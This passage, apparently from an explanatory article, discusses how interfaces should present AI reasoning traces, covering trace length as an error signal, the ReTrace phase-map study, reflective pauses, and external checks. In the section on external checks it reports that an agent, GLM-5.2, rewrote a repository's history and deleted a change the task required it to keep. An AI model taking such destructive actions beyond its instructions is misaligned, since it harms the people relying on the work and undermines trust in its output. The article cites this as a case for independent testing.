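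Developers could still use trace length without showing it to users. Devic and colleagues found that length and a model's stated confidence together predicted errors better than either did alone. A developer could combine them into one estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong, check it against marked answers and use it to choose the wording users see. Users would benefit from the information in trace length without having to interpret it. The developer would still have to redo the estimate for each model and task, but a mistake in it would be less obvious to users than a mistaken warning about length.

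### A map of the trace

People may read too much into length because they can't easily see what a long trace contains. *ReTrace* describes a system meant to make this easier. The system splits a trace into numbered steps at its line breaks. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts the steps into up to four phases: defining the problem, working out a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. It also briefly summarizes each phase. Users see the phases as colored blocks or on a timeline, and can click through to the original text.

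Eighteen people tried the raw text, the blocks and the timeline, each with a different problem that DeepSeek's R1 had solved. One problem was to find the total number of clips Natalia sold if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. R1 spent 65 percent of its steps on that problem checking and refining. It spent 88 percent of its steps that way on a question about the number of years between two historical events.

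People who read the raw text misjudged this share by a median of 14.6 percentage points. With the displays they were off by only 0.3 points, as expected, since the displays showed the share directly. People also summarised R1's approach better with the displays, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 with either display and 1 with the raw text. The blocks significantly reduced the effort people reported. Seventeen of the 18 people preferred one of the displays to the raw text.

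None of this helped them judge whether the answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy to check by hand, so there was almost no room to improve. It is unknown whether such a display would help with a question the reader can't solve.

Each phase's share of the reasoning may be the most useful part of the map for someone inclined to trust long reasoning. One participant noticed that R1 had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. The map shows the remaining steps as repeated checks, which a timer would have counted as more thought. Some participants doubted the answer more after seeing how often R1 hesitated, but most said that understanding the reasoning made them more confident. A clear map could therefore make people more confident in a wrong answer.

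*ReTrace* also labels steps in which the model abandons an approach. A similar display could report the share of failed steps, which Feng and colleagues measured. It would need the full reasoning text, which *ReTrace* had for R1. A map based on another company's summary could show only what was included in the summary.

### Pauses that prompt reflection

Some designers slow people down on purpose. Tan and colleagues review work on "positive friction", small obstacles such as pauses, questions and required steps that interrupt automatic responses and encourage people to think. According to the studies they cite, well-framed delays can help people tell correct advice from incorrect and make them less likely to rely too much on an AI.

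Such a pause needs to give people something to think about. Few people in Tan and colleagues' own experiment used the wait productively, perhaps because they had only a pulsing cursor to look at. An interface could instead ask users for their own answer before revealing the AI's, or show the AI's answer but make them wait a few seconds before accepting it. Even that wouldn't protect them completely, since the AI's reasoning still seems to have swayed the hiring managers after they had made their own decision.

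Interfaces can slow readers down without a timer by marking the text. Tan and colleagues describe a study in which colored highlights showed how confident the AI was, what it had left out and which claims were contested. A moderate number of highlights encouraged critical reading, but people skimmed when there were too few and found the task a burden when there were too many. Pauses probably work the same way. A doctor might accept a pause before each prescription, but would soon learn to click past one that followed every question.

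A reflective pause is also an artificial delay, but it is honest if the interface states its purpose. A message such as "Compare this with the patient's chart before you continue" works even if no one believes the AI is still thinking.

### Checks outside the model

A test that doesn't depend on the model is better evidence than any display of its reasoning. Sun and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which an agent had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 did more checking than at a lower setting, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a change that the task required it to keep. An external test caught the mistake, while the lower-effort run passed.

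Programmers can check an answer by running tests, and accountants can add up the figures again. Links to sources let readers check factual answers in a similar way, and they reduced agreement with wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Showing arguments for and against an answer is a weaker substitute, since both come from a model.

Comparing several answers to the same question is another partial check. Google lets Gemini users open other drafts of the latest response for some prompts. If the drafts conflict, at least one must be wrong or incomplete. Matching drafts may still share the same mistake, so agreement is weaker evidence than a passed test.

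### Casual use, expert review and model rankings

Hiding the length is probably the best default for casual use. People ask a general chatbot about everything from recipes to contracts, often without the knowledge to check the answer, and the company can't measure a reliable threshold for each kind of question. The interface can show that the model is still working, but there is little reason to leave the number of seconds above the finished answer. A summary of the reasoning can remain one click away. The answer should include a statement of confidence, provided the developer has tested that wording against marked answers, and it should link to any available sources.

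Expert review is a better setting for explaining length. A tax firm or a hospital department asks similar questions repeatedly and has people who can mark the answers, so it can measure a threshold and keep it up to date. Reviewers should record their own view first, then see the AI's answer with its estimated reliability, and open the trace or a map of it when they want to check a step. Showing them the full trace every time is harder to justify, because step-by-step reasoning didn't clearly help the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study reject wrong diagnoses. The organisation should still keep all the traces, because it will need them to update the threshold and investigate mistakes.

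Sites that rank models by votes should equalise the pace and tell visitors they do so. If they show reasoning at all, they should show the same amount for both models, or voters may reward a model for the size of its panel. Instead of cutting answers to the same length, they would do better to publish the raw and corrected rankings side by side, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, because the extra text may contain something useful and cutting it would change what people are judging.
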